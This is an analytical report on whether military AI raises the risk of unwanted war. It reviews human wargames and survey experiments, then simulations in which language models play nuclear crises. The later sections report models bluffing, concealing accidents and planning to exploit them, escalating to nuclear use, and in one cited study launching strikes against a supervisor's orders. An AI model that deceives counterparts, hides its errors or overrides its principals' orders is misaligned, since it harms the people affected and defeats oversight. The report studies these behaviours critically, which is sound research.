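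Some experiments have found the opposite problem, *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is trustworthy. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that found strong aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Participants were less averse, and considered the advice more carefully, when the software explained its recommendations. The study is probably *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which used a close replica of a real targeting system.

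The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and recorded what participants did, rather than asking them what they would do. The findings suggest that people may sometimes ignore data from an AI system entirely, although most researchers had assumed that users would at least consider it.

Aversion can also lead to mistaken strikes, even though it leaves a person in charge. For example, a commander who ignores a correct warning that a barracks has become a school will hit the school. Kahn and colleagues count the *Vincennes* as a case of aversion because its crew overrode correct data.

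These results are compatible because the tasks were different. Skitka's students were watching for rare problems while busy with something else, and they relied on the computer to notice them. In the targeting study, people paid close attention to a decision that could kill civilians, and they doubted the machine. An analyst who has to clear hundreds of targets before morning is in a position more like the students', even though lives are at stake. The pace of the work may therefore affect automation bias as much as the attitudes of the people doing it.

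### Crisis games with an unknown rival

The studies so far are about people using their own side's AI, but leaders in a crisis also have to guess what the other side's AI can do. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran two games in early 2023 to see how such guesses affect decisions, and described the results in *Algorithmic Stability*.

The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They advised Green, a nuclear-armed state whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. CSIS divided the players at random into two groups with almost identical briefings. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, which roughly matched Green's. The other knew that Purple had military AI but not how good it was or how Purple used it.

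The game had three rounds:

1. A dispute breaks out, and each player picks three responses from 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information options.
2. Purple strikes an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing about 20 of Orange's troops and four advisers from Green.
3. Purple attacks both countries with conventional weapons, hits some of Green's satellites and early-warning radars, and threatens to use nuclear weapons.

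Purple's moves followed a script. It would escalate whatever the players did, though they did not know this.

| Decision | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the first response | More of the mildest options (10 choices against 4) | More mid-level options (60 per cent of choices against 36) | No, on average |
| Preferred military target | Systems that help Purple's leaders decide | Purple's weapons | No |
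| Estimated risk of nuclear escalation | Similar | Similar | No |
| Reply to the widespread attack | Limited strikes | A stronger conventional attack | Yes |

Players who did not understand Purple's AI used more diplomacy at first, to reach the humans behind the machines. Once the war had started, they attacked more forcefully. They called this "escalating to de-escalate" and hoped that a decisive blow would make up for what they did not know. Players who understood Purple's AI held back, partly to leave both Purple's leaders and its algorithms a way out.

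CSIS concluded that the findings run against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The design does not fully support this conclusion, because Purple had AI in both versions of the game, so the comparison tested only the effect of knowing about it. CSIS recommends adding a version in which the rival has no AI. The game also could not have produced a flash war, because the players had time to talk and Purple's script could not react to their moves.

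There were also few players. If 30 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other were inclined to escalate, a comparison of about 15 people with about 14 would miss the difference more often than not. The lack of significant results is therefore only weak evidence that AI made no difference.

The one significant result also needs caution. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. With six independent tests and no real differences, there would be about a 26 per cent chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The players had also discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive person could have shifted several answers.

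The discussions may be more useful than the statistics. In both groups, players wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region, but worried that Purple's warning software would flag this as preparation for an attack. Inadvertent escalation could begin this way, but the players judged that the information was worth the risk and decided to send the aircraft and sensors anyway.

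Some players were reassured that software trained on past events would seldom predict a war, because wars are rare. Whether it would depends on the data its owners give it. In the 1980s, a Soviet computer program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that Soviet officials gave it selective data that confirmed their fears. This contributed to their alarm over a NATO nuclear exercise in November 1983.

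### Nuclear threats carried out by a machine

In their own experiments on deliberate threats, Schwartz and Horowitz used samples of the British public and members of Parliament (MPs) to test Schelling's idea that a threat is more believable if an automatic device will carry it out. There is hardly any historical evidence on this idea because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. All participants first read a vague warning from President Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft to defend Estonia. They then read one of two versions of his explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignores the warning. In the automated version, an AI system will launch the weapon if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given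 the order.

The first study had 800 participants, and about half read each explicit version. Compared with the other group, those who read about the automated system thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They also rated the risk of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent of the other group.

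The wording may have contributed to these results, because the automated version stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In a second study, with about 1,060 people, Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on willingness to defend Estonia was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 they gave the second version to 117 MPs. Each MP read both explicit threats, in random order.

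| MPs' answers | Vague threat | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Average estimate of the chance of accidental nuclear use | Not measured | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, even though automation made almost no difference to how likely they thought a nuclear attack was or how much they feared an accident.

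Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an automated system, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have expected voters to forgive a retreat more readily if a machine was in charge. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. The difference matters because better intelligence might change the mind of a government that retreats out of uncertainty, but not one looking for an excuse to retreat.

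The effects were moderate. Fakti.bg, summarising a later article by Schwartz and Horowitz, reports that most participants did not change their position. It adds that a state might pretend to have an automated system, because doubt about whether it exists could be enough to make an opponent back down. The experiment removed this doubt by having intelligence agencies confirm the threat, but a real government could not count on such confirmation.

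These studies did not measure whether an automated threat could provoke an attack on the launch system itself. Their questions covered sending missiles and aircraft to Estonia, and other military help. A government that feared an accidental launch might be tempted to destroy the system first, in which case the threat would have made war more likely instead of making the government back down.

### Machines that act during the game

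The research organisation RAND ran a wargame with autonomous weapons for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The players represented the United States, Japan and China in a future crisis in which all sides had many of these weapons. They could choose how much the machines did without human approval, and they used these choices to signal resolve. The speed of the machines then led to escalation that the players had not intended.

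RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. RAND's finding comes from a single exploratory game with no comparison group, so it doesn't measure how much the machines increased the risk. A similar game with slower weapons might also have escalated.

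The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. In an earlier series of games, she and two colleagues studied a related technology, cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Their 580 players, who included military officers, officials and academics, worked in groups to handle a crisis between two nuclear states. Some groups learned that they could hack the enemy's nuclear command, some learned that their own might be vulnerable, and others learned both or neither.

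Many groups that could hack the enemy did so. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. By contrast, fear for their own systems did not push groups into striking first, but it encouraged them to pre-delegate or automate the decision to launch, which could make an accidental war more likely later.

These results fit only part of Schelling's theory of reciprocal fear, because Schneider's players were more dangerous when they felt confident than when they felt afraid. An armed force that overrates its AI could therefore be a greater risk in a crisis than one that worries about its rival's AI.

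Schneider has since run games on AI itself. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* reports that the technology in her scenario, set in May 2026, seemed futuristic when she began but now seems less so. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 107 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The study uses their decisions mainly as a benchmark for language models playing the same game.

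### Whether AI made players hastier

RAND's players lost control of the pace, while CSIS's players looked for ways to slow it down. The main reason is probably that the rules of RAND's game allowed machines to act between the players' decisions, whereas in the CSIS game nothing happened until a person chose it. The two games suggest that experienced people try to be careful when they have the chance, and that autonomy matters most when it removes that chance.

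Uncertainty may make people attack harder in a war that has already started without making them start a nuclear one. Players in the CSIS game attacked harder when they did not understand the enemy's AI. They were already at war and were choosing how strongly to reply with conventional weapons. In Schneider's games, groups that feared for their own command systems were considering whether to use nuclear weapons first, and they did not.

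A workshop reported in the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* found that escalation depends on the target, the physical damage and the number of casualties, not on whether a weapon uses AI. This could be another reason for the mixed results, since games would then show an effect of AI mainly when it changes what gets destroyed or how quickly. However, the report also says that speed and opaque software leave more room for misperception.

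### Whether machines made threats clearer

RAND found that uncrewed forces may be a weaker deterrent, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz found that automation can strengthen a threat. These findings can both be true, because removing a crew has a different effect from removing a human decision. A crewed ship shows commitment because its government would feel bound to avenge any sailors killed in an attack, while an uncrewed ship has no sailors to put at risk. An automated launch system shows commitment because its owner gives up the chance to reconsider.

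A threat can also be both credible and unclear. British participants in the first two studies were more inclined to believe that the automated system would fire if NATO crossed the line, but also that it might fire even if NATO did not. Deterrence depends on the first belief, but the second weakens it because a country has less reason to obey a threat if it may be attacked anyway. The MPs did not share this fear of accidents, possibly because they had more faith in military testing.

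The experiment also made the signal unusually easy to read. In the scenario, Putin announced the rule and NATO's intelligence agencies confirmed it. In RAND's game, players had to infer what an opponent meant by giving its machines more freedom. Outside a game, a state may not notice that its opponent has changed the settings.

### What hypothetical choices can show

Random assignment is the main strength of these experiments. When two large groups differ only in what they read, a difference in their answers is good evidence that the text caused it. The British surveys can therefore isolate the effect of automation, which is not possible with historical cases.

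It is much harder to know whether the same effect would appear in a real crisis, and its size in a survey is a poor guide to how large it would be. An MP answering a survey has not spoken to the prime minister, slept badly or thought about family in London, as they might in a crisis. Fear could make a real leader more cautious than a survey participant, or it could make the leader act sooner to end the suspense.

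Wargames come closer to the real setting because players argue, misunderstand each other and face the consequences of their decisions during the game. But they produce few decisions to compare. If 107 experts play in teams of five, there are only about 21 teams. Team members also influence each other, so one persuasive player could change a team's result.

Small games are especially bad at estimating the risk of rare disasters. If 20 teams play and none uses nuclear weapons, the true rate for teams like them could still be as high as about 14 per cent. Larger series may overestimate the risk, because players may be curious about what happens next and face no real danger. The 11 to 21 per cent rate of nuclear use in Schneider's games is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a real government would launch.

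Most of the studies also leave out the speed premium or mix it with something else. Horowitz and Kahn cut the time and hid the aircraft at the same time, CSIS changed what players knew, and Schwartz and Horowitz changed who controlled the launch. RAND's game included fast machines but had no slower version for comparison. A more direct test would give officers the same evidence and AI advice, some of it wrong, and either 2 or 20 minutes to decide.

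Wargames are better for showing that something can go wrong than for estimating how often it will. In a single game, RAND found that settings chosen for autonomous systems to show resolve can later lead to an attack nobody wanted. A navy could look for the same problem in its own exercises before sending autonomous ships into a disputed strait.

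## Crisis simulations played by language models

Language models can play through the same crisis hundreds of times in a few hours, which no group of experts could do, and write out a reason for each move. Researchers have therefore put models in charge of imaginary states, often with alarming results. But the same model can look cautious in one simulation and reckless in another, so a simulation's design matters at least as much as its main result.

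### The 2024 studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran wargames in which five off-the-shelf models acted as leaders of invented nations. All five escalated, in ways the researchers found hard to predict. The models tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that the models still chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones.

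In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 107 experts who played a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) summarise the study in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, writing that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed.

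These studies raised the worry that a model advising a government might push it towards war. They tested models that are now very old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, but the worry also applies to newer ones. The same 2026 paper on arms control describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, in which some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and better reasoning did not help. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted the design of Rivera and colleagues to realistic conflicts and extended it to legal and moral harm.

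### Payne's nuclear crisis game

Most of the earlier games were too short or too simple for a player to build a reputation and then exploit it. Payne (2026) designed a longer one for *AI Arms and Influence*, played by Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

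The two states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear warheads and the other had a much larger army. In every turn, each model went through three stages:

1. **Reflection.** It assessed the situation, the opponent's honesty and its own skill at forecasting.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. **Decision.** It announced a public signal and chose a private action, which did not have to match.

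Both sides moved at the same time, so neither knew what the other would do. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw only a description of each action in words. Payne also gave each action a number, which he hid from the models and used to work out the result.

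The side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two sides' actions was bigger. A side won by getting far enough ahead or, in some scenarios, by holding more territory at the deadline.

Separating signals from actions allowed Payne to measure bluffing. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals about 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but in the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear threats began, it went further than announced in 70 per cent of cases, so an opponent that learned to trust it early in a crisis would have misjudged it later.

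### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

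These percentages come from very few games. If deadlines made no difference, splits as lopsided as Claude's and GPT-5.2's would each still occur about 6 per cent of the time. The two results also overlap, because three of Claude's four defeats under a deadline were against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 played Gemini, the weakest player overall, in five of its eight games with a deadline but in only one of its four games without one.

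The evidence that GPT-5.2's behaviour changed under a deadline is stronger than the evidence that its results did. Without a deadline, it reached the level of a nuclear strike in one game out of six, counting the game it played against itself once for each side. With a deadline, it did so in all eight. In one game, it was behind on the last turn of a contest for mineral deposits. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon on the battlefield and won.

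Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. The games with deadlines included those in which a leader faced a surprise nuclear attack or the overthrow of the government. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power, so the two groups differed in their stakes as well as their time limits.

A deadline in this game also differed from the time pressure that worries military planners. GPT-5.2 had as much opportunity to reason on turn 15 as on turn 1, but there was no later turn in which its opponent could retaliate. Game theorists have long known that players behave worse in a final round, since they will not face the consequences in a later one. The result is therefore much better evidence about a leader who thinks this is the last chance to avoid defeat than about one who has five minutes to check an alarm.

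### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

News reports often gave a figure of 95 per cent without making clear what it counted. King's College London, where Payne works, said in its press release that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that battlefield nuclear weapons were used in almost all the games. His paper reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and that at least one side reached the level of tactical use, also in 95 per cent.

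| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Games with at least one side at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Tactical use, such as a strike on a military target | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Threat of a strategic strike on cities | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% | 3 cases |

The only game without tactical use was the one GPT-5.2 played against itself. It lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling.

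The count of tactical nuclear use may be slightly too high. Payne set the threshold at the rung for a limited strike, but two of the rungs above it are threats against cities. A model that jumped straight to such a threat would be counted even if it had fired nothing. Payne mentions three cases in which a state made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more routine than it was. The models made about 650 decisions. An appendix lists 28 at or above the level of a limited strike, excluding those on the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had reached that level on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11 per cent of decisions. A game of 16 turns contains 32 decisions, so if each carried a 5 per cent risk, the game would have an 81 per cent chance of at least one nuclear strike.

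Even if the chance of nuclear use at each decision is low, a single use in a real crisis would be a catastrophe. The number of decisions still matters when comparing studies, because a test that asks for a single answer will produce a much lower figure than a long game, even if the model behaves the same way in both.

Nuclear threats seldom made the opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, most of which were signals and threats. After actual nuclear use, the paper gives a rate of 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they took was to return forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of decisions.

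### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne included a rule for accidents. When a model chose an action at or above the level of nuclear signalling, there was a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. The percentage depended on how the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The model whose action was replaced learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the resulting action.

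There were 46 accidents, spread over 18 of the 21 games (86 per cent). This high rate resulted from the rule that each nuclear-level action had a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident. Under that rule, a game with 20 such actions has an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident, however careful the players are. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrongly took the 86 per cent figure to mean that the models had chosen actions beyond what their own reasoning supported.

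Payne's prompts encouraged the models to consider telling the other side about an accident, but no model ever did. Some planned to take advantage of the confusion. GPT-5.2 wrote that its accident had opened a "madman" window, because the rival might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude wrote that an accident might give cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, and another time expressed concern that an accident had revealed that it was reluctant to escalate deliberately.

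When an accident happened to the other side, the models tended to treat it as deliberate. After an accident on Claude's side, GPT-5.2 described Claude as having a "consistent escalation bias". Gemini took Claude's record of going further than it had signalled as proof that Claude was willing to break international norms. Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, in which people explain someone's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances.

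The fourth claim in the case for unwanted war describes this misreading, but in this game suspicion was partly justified. Suppose that in 100 turns a rival goes beyond its signal 20 times on purpose and 10 times by accident. A surprised opponent would be right to suspect aggression but wrong to ignore the one in three chance of an accident. The models seem to have ignored that chance.

The game gave the models little reason to admit an accident. A player could make a public statement but had no evidence to support it, and an admission earned no territory. A real government could back up such a statement by opening its records, disciplining an officer or pulling back the unit involved. The models' silence shows how a purely competitive player might behave after a malfunction, but it doesn't show what a player that valued peace would do.

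Accidents also caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and a campaign of battlefield strikes "strictly limited" to military targets in the other, but the accident rule turned both into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose strategic war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario about a feared first strike. Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose it, but the main text is clear that it did not.

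A mock headline in a forum post described strategic nuclear war as twice as likely to occur by accident as by an AI's decision. This accurately summarizes the three cases, but the ratio reflects a probability that Payne picked and a rule that could turn a limited campaign into an attack on a capital in one step.

### One model in three studies

Three research groups tested GPT-5.2 in 2026, which makes it possible to see how much depends on the test.

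| Test | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice in a crisis written by experts | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A long contest with another model | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | A contest with a known last turn | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | A final move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of answers |

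Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 76 scenarios about escalation and others about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They asked each question five times, shuffled the possible answers and collected about 380,000 responses. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent.

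The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some variation is normal because the researchers used a setting that allows some randomness. They have no answers from human experts to the same questions, so they can't say whether the models were more or less warlike than people.

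In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had each of nine language models advise the only nuclear power in a board game on its final move. According to the prompt, the power's leaders expected it to win, and a launch would bring immediate victory without retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians. Four of the nine models launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every version.

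The others were more sensitive to wording. When its side was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English, the rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 per cent. The strategic situation was the same in all these tests, and each figure comes from 30 runs, which is enough to show an effect of this size.

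League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got different results from their own game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). Two nuclear states, Red and Blue, had a border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely. They avoided war, and did so again when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

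Nuclear use in the simulations has not risen or fallen steadily with newer models since 2024. It was rare in the early games, nearly universal in Payne's and rare again in the tests by Jensen and colleagues. The studies differed in both models and design, but the results for GPT-5.2 suggest that design explains much of the variation.

### Competing explanations for the escalation

Payne's scoring rewarded whichever side escalated further. A threat to destroy cities gained no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules also rewarded willingness to use one. In the first-strike scenario, the prompt said that the side that struck first would probably survive and that failing to act meant certain destruction, so the instructions themselves created Schelling's premium on haste. A player that conceded anything lost territory. This may be a large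 part of why no model made concessions, though Payne suggests that training or a fear of looking weak could also explain it.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that we should expect language models to escalate readily because they learned about nuclear strategy from text. The classic books are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or living with defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

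This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because models trained on much of the same literature behaved very differently from each other, and GPT-5.2 behaved differently from one scenario to the next. Models may learn arguments for escalation from the literature, while the prompt determines when they use them.

League and Dawson suspect that telling a model to win causes escalation, but they do not claim to have shown it. They ran each of the three versions of their game only a few times. Players had no assigned goals and no menu of actions, so the game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, and League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered.

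One proposed experiment would run a single model through a single crisis, varying only whether the model has an assigned goal and whether it picks its actions from a menu. That makes four versions, and a few hundred runs would be enough. If the goal alone accounted for the differences in the model's behavior, the earlier studies' results would largely reflect the instructions given to the models. The experiment would not rule out an effect of training text, which may shape how a model pursues a goal it has been given.

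Running an existing game more times would measure one model's behavior under those rules more precisely, but it would not remove any bias in the model or the rules. League and Dawson also found that models sometimes repeat historical events instead of responding to the game. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier.

### Payne's caveats

Payne anticipated several of these objections in the paper. He writes that 21 games can reveal major patterns but cannot support firm statistical conclusions, that seven scenarios are a small sample of possible crises, and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested. He describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial.

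He also answers the charge that a Cold War setting primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. Each model played both sides, and the three kept their distinctive styles in the same setting. He argues that they would have behaved alike if the setting had determined the results. This is a good argument about the differences between the models, but it does not explain why all three escalated so far, because a setting can make every model escalate more and still leave large differences between them.

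In *Shall we play a game?*, a post published with the study, Payne (2026) writes that he wanted to know both what the models did and why. The main evidence for their motives is the reasons they wrote. He had each model write its assessment before it chose an action, which makes it less likely that the reasons were invented afterwards, but a model can still write one thing and act on another. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often described its losing position accurately and then did little about it.

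Touchent found a closer link in one condition. When Claude used moral words such as "civilians" in its English reasoning, it launched in 1 of 13 runs, compared with 11 of 17 when it did not. Even there, something else in the model may have caused both the words and the decision.

### Why the models resemble advisers more than weapons

The models in these studies each read a description of a crisis and wrote a recommendation. None controlled a weapon, so their role was much closer to that of a decision-support system than to that of an autonomous weapon. The studies offer almost no evidence of how weapons cope with bad data, because the models received tidy summaries written by someone else, while a drone that picks its own target has to recognise objects through smoke or jamming.

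Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. Payne writes that nobody proposes giving such decisions to language models. The models are more likely to cause harm when used in staff work before a decision. The Arms Control Association warns that models used to define a problem or analyse a mission can amplify the effect of other information on nuclear decisions, even if they are not connected to the launch system.

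Unstable advice is a particular danger in this role. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of its answers to a question, and ten staff officers each ask it once, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation. An officer who asks only once cannot know that most of the other answers were milder. Asking several times would expose the disagreement, but the officer may not think to do so.

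A model could also distort a government's picture of its enemy. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this may reflect real policy, since a quarter of the examined responses with China as the acting state mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But an analyst who used such a model to play North Korea might overestimate the chance of attack, and leaders compare that estimate with their threshold for striking first.

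The direction of the bias is also inconsistent, so an armed force could not simply correct for it. An earlier benchmark, CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, found that models were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. It used other models and covered foreign policy crises in general rather than nuclear options.

People may be less willing to reject a model's advice when they are short of time. Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao, a researcher at Princeton University, as saying that very short timelines may give military planners a stronger incentive to rely on AI.

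The problem would remain even if League and Dawson's suspicion proved correct. Military staffs usually begin with an objective and often with a date, so an officer who asks a model for options may include the same details that turned the simulated crises nuclear. A headquarters could check for this by putting each question to the model twice, with and without the objective and deadline, and comparing the answers before anyone acts on them.

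## Agreements and rules meant to reduce the danger

An armed force can check its own software but not a rival's, so governments have discussed *confidence-building measures*, such as sharing information, giving notice of military activity or agreeing how forces should behave when they meet. Under arms control, by contrast, states give up a weapon or a way of using it. The table matches the main proposals of both kinds with the four claims in the argument that military AI could lead to unwanted war.

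| Measure | Claim it would weaken | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards and the Political Declaration | Rivalry leads states to field AI too early | Nobody checks whether states comply |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Speed shortens the time for human review | Warning and advice that come before the decision |
| A treaty on autonomous weapons | Systems err or behave unexpectedly | States have not agreed to negotiate one |
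| An agreement on incidents between autonomous systems | The opponent cannot tell error from intent | It is only a proposal |

### Testing standards and the Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree to test military AI rigorously throughout its life, to train users to guard against automation bias, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon had adopted similar principles on testing and deactivation in 2020. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

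The declaration is not legally binding and sets no minimum standard for testing, so a ministry could cut a trial from six months to six weeks and still call it rigorous. The country that launched it now has a defence department board that can waive testing rules. CNAS warned in 2021 that a state undermines such principles for everyone if its actions plainly contradict them. But it also said they could be useful inside ministries, where a test engineer can point to an official commitment when a programme manager wants to skip a step.

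CNAS suggests that states publish their methods for testing military AI, but not the results, and then agree on common standards. The main drawback is that better testing would also make a rival's weapons more reliable. Suppose that sharing test methods cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident with a rival's system from 4 to 2 per cent, and that such an accident would do 10 units of harm. Sharing then prevents an average of 0.2 units of harm a year. If the rival's more reliable weapons would do an extra 20 units of harm in a war, sharing is worthwhile only while the chance of war is below 1 per cent a year. Rivals therefore have less reason to share their methods as war becomes more likely.

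A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has sought wider support for such principles, but that support is shrinking. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counts more than 50 supporters for the 2023 summit's document and more than 60 for the 2024 one. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a set of 20 principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. An undated list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names.

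The United States and China both declined to sign. Delegates told Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some other countries wary of joint agreements. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Britain, France and Pakistan are on the Spanish list. Ukraine signed while fighting a war in which it relies heavily on drones, which suggests that it did not expect the principles to restrict it much.

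### Human control of nuclear launch

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States pledged to keep a human in the loop for both "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of this commitment later that year, according to Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official interviewed by ChinaTalk.

The word "informing" makes the American pledge fairly broad. The pledge seems to cover the officers who assess a missile warning before anyone calls the president, but it does not keep AI out of their work or protect them from automation bias.

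In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi would not call this an agreement, because the two governments only put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. He still considers it a success, and his fellow guest Chris McGuire notes that China rarely says anything about nuclear policy.

The 2024 sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments could let software detect a supposed attack, estimate its size and rank the possible replies, and they would still be keeping their word as long as a leader chose the reply. In the 1983 false alarm, the danger came from a mistaken computer warning, even though the decision was still left to people. The sentence would even allow the Perimeter system as Yarynich described it, since officers in a bunker would have made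 the final decision.

States are unlikely to ban AI from nuclear warning, because it may help them detect attacks. They could instead limit how far they rely on it, for example by promising not to treat a warning as confirmed until a second type of sensor with separate software also indicated an attack. A rival could not verify this promise, but a state would have its own reasons to keep it.

CNAS argues that cheating on a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch would matter relatively little, because most states would sign only if they already planned to keep people in charge. If so, the pledge may not change what those states do, at least until a later government is tempted to automate. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may refuse to sign. Banning systems like Perimeter might also give such a state more reason to launch on warning.

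CNAS also suggests banning uncrewed submarines and bombers that carry nuclear weapons. It knew of none in service in 2021, and states usually find it easier to give up a weapon before they have deployed it.

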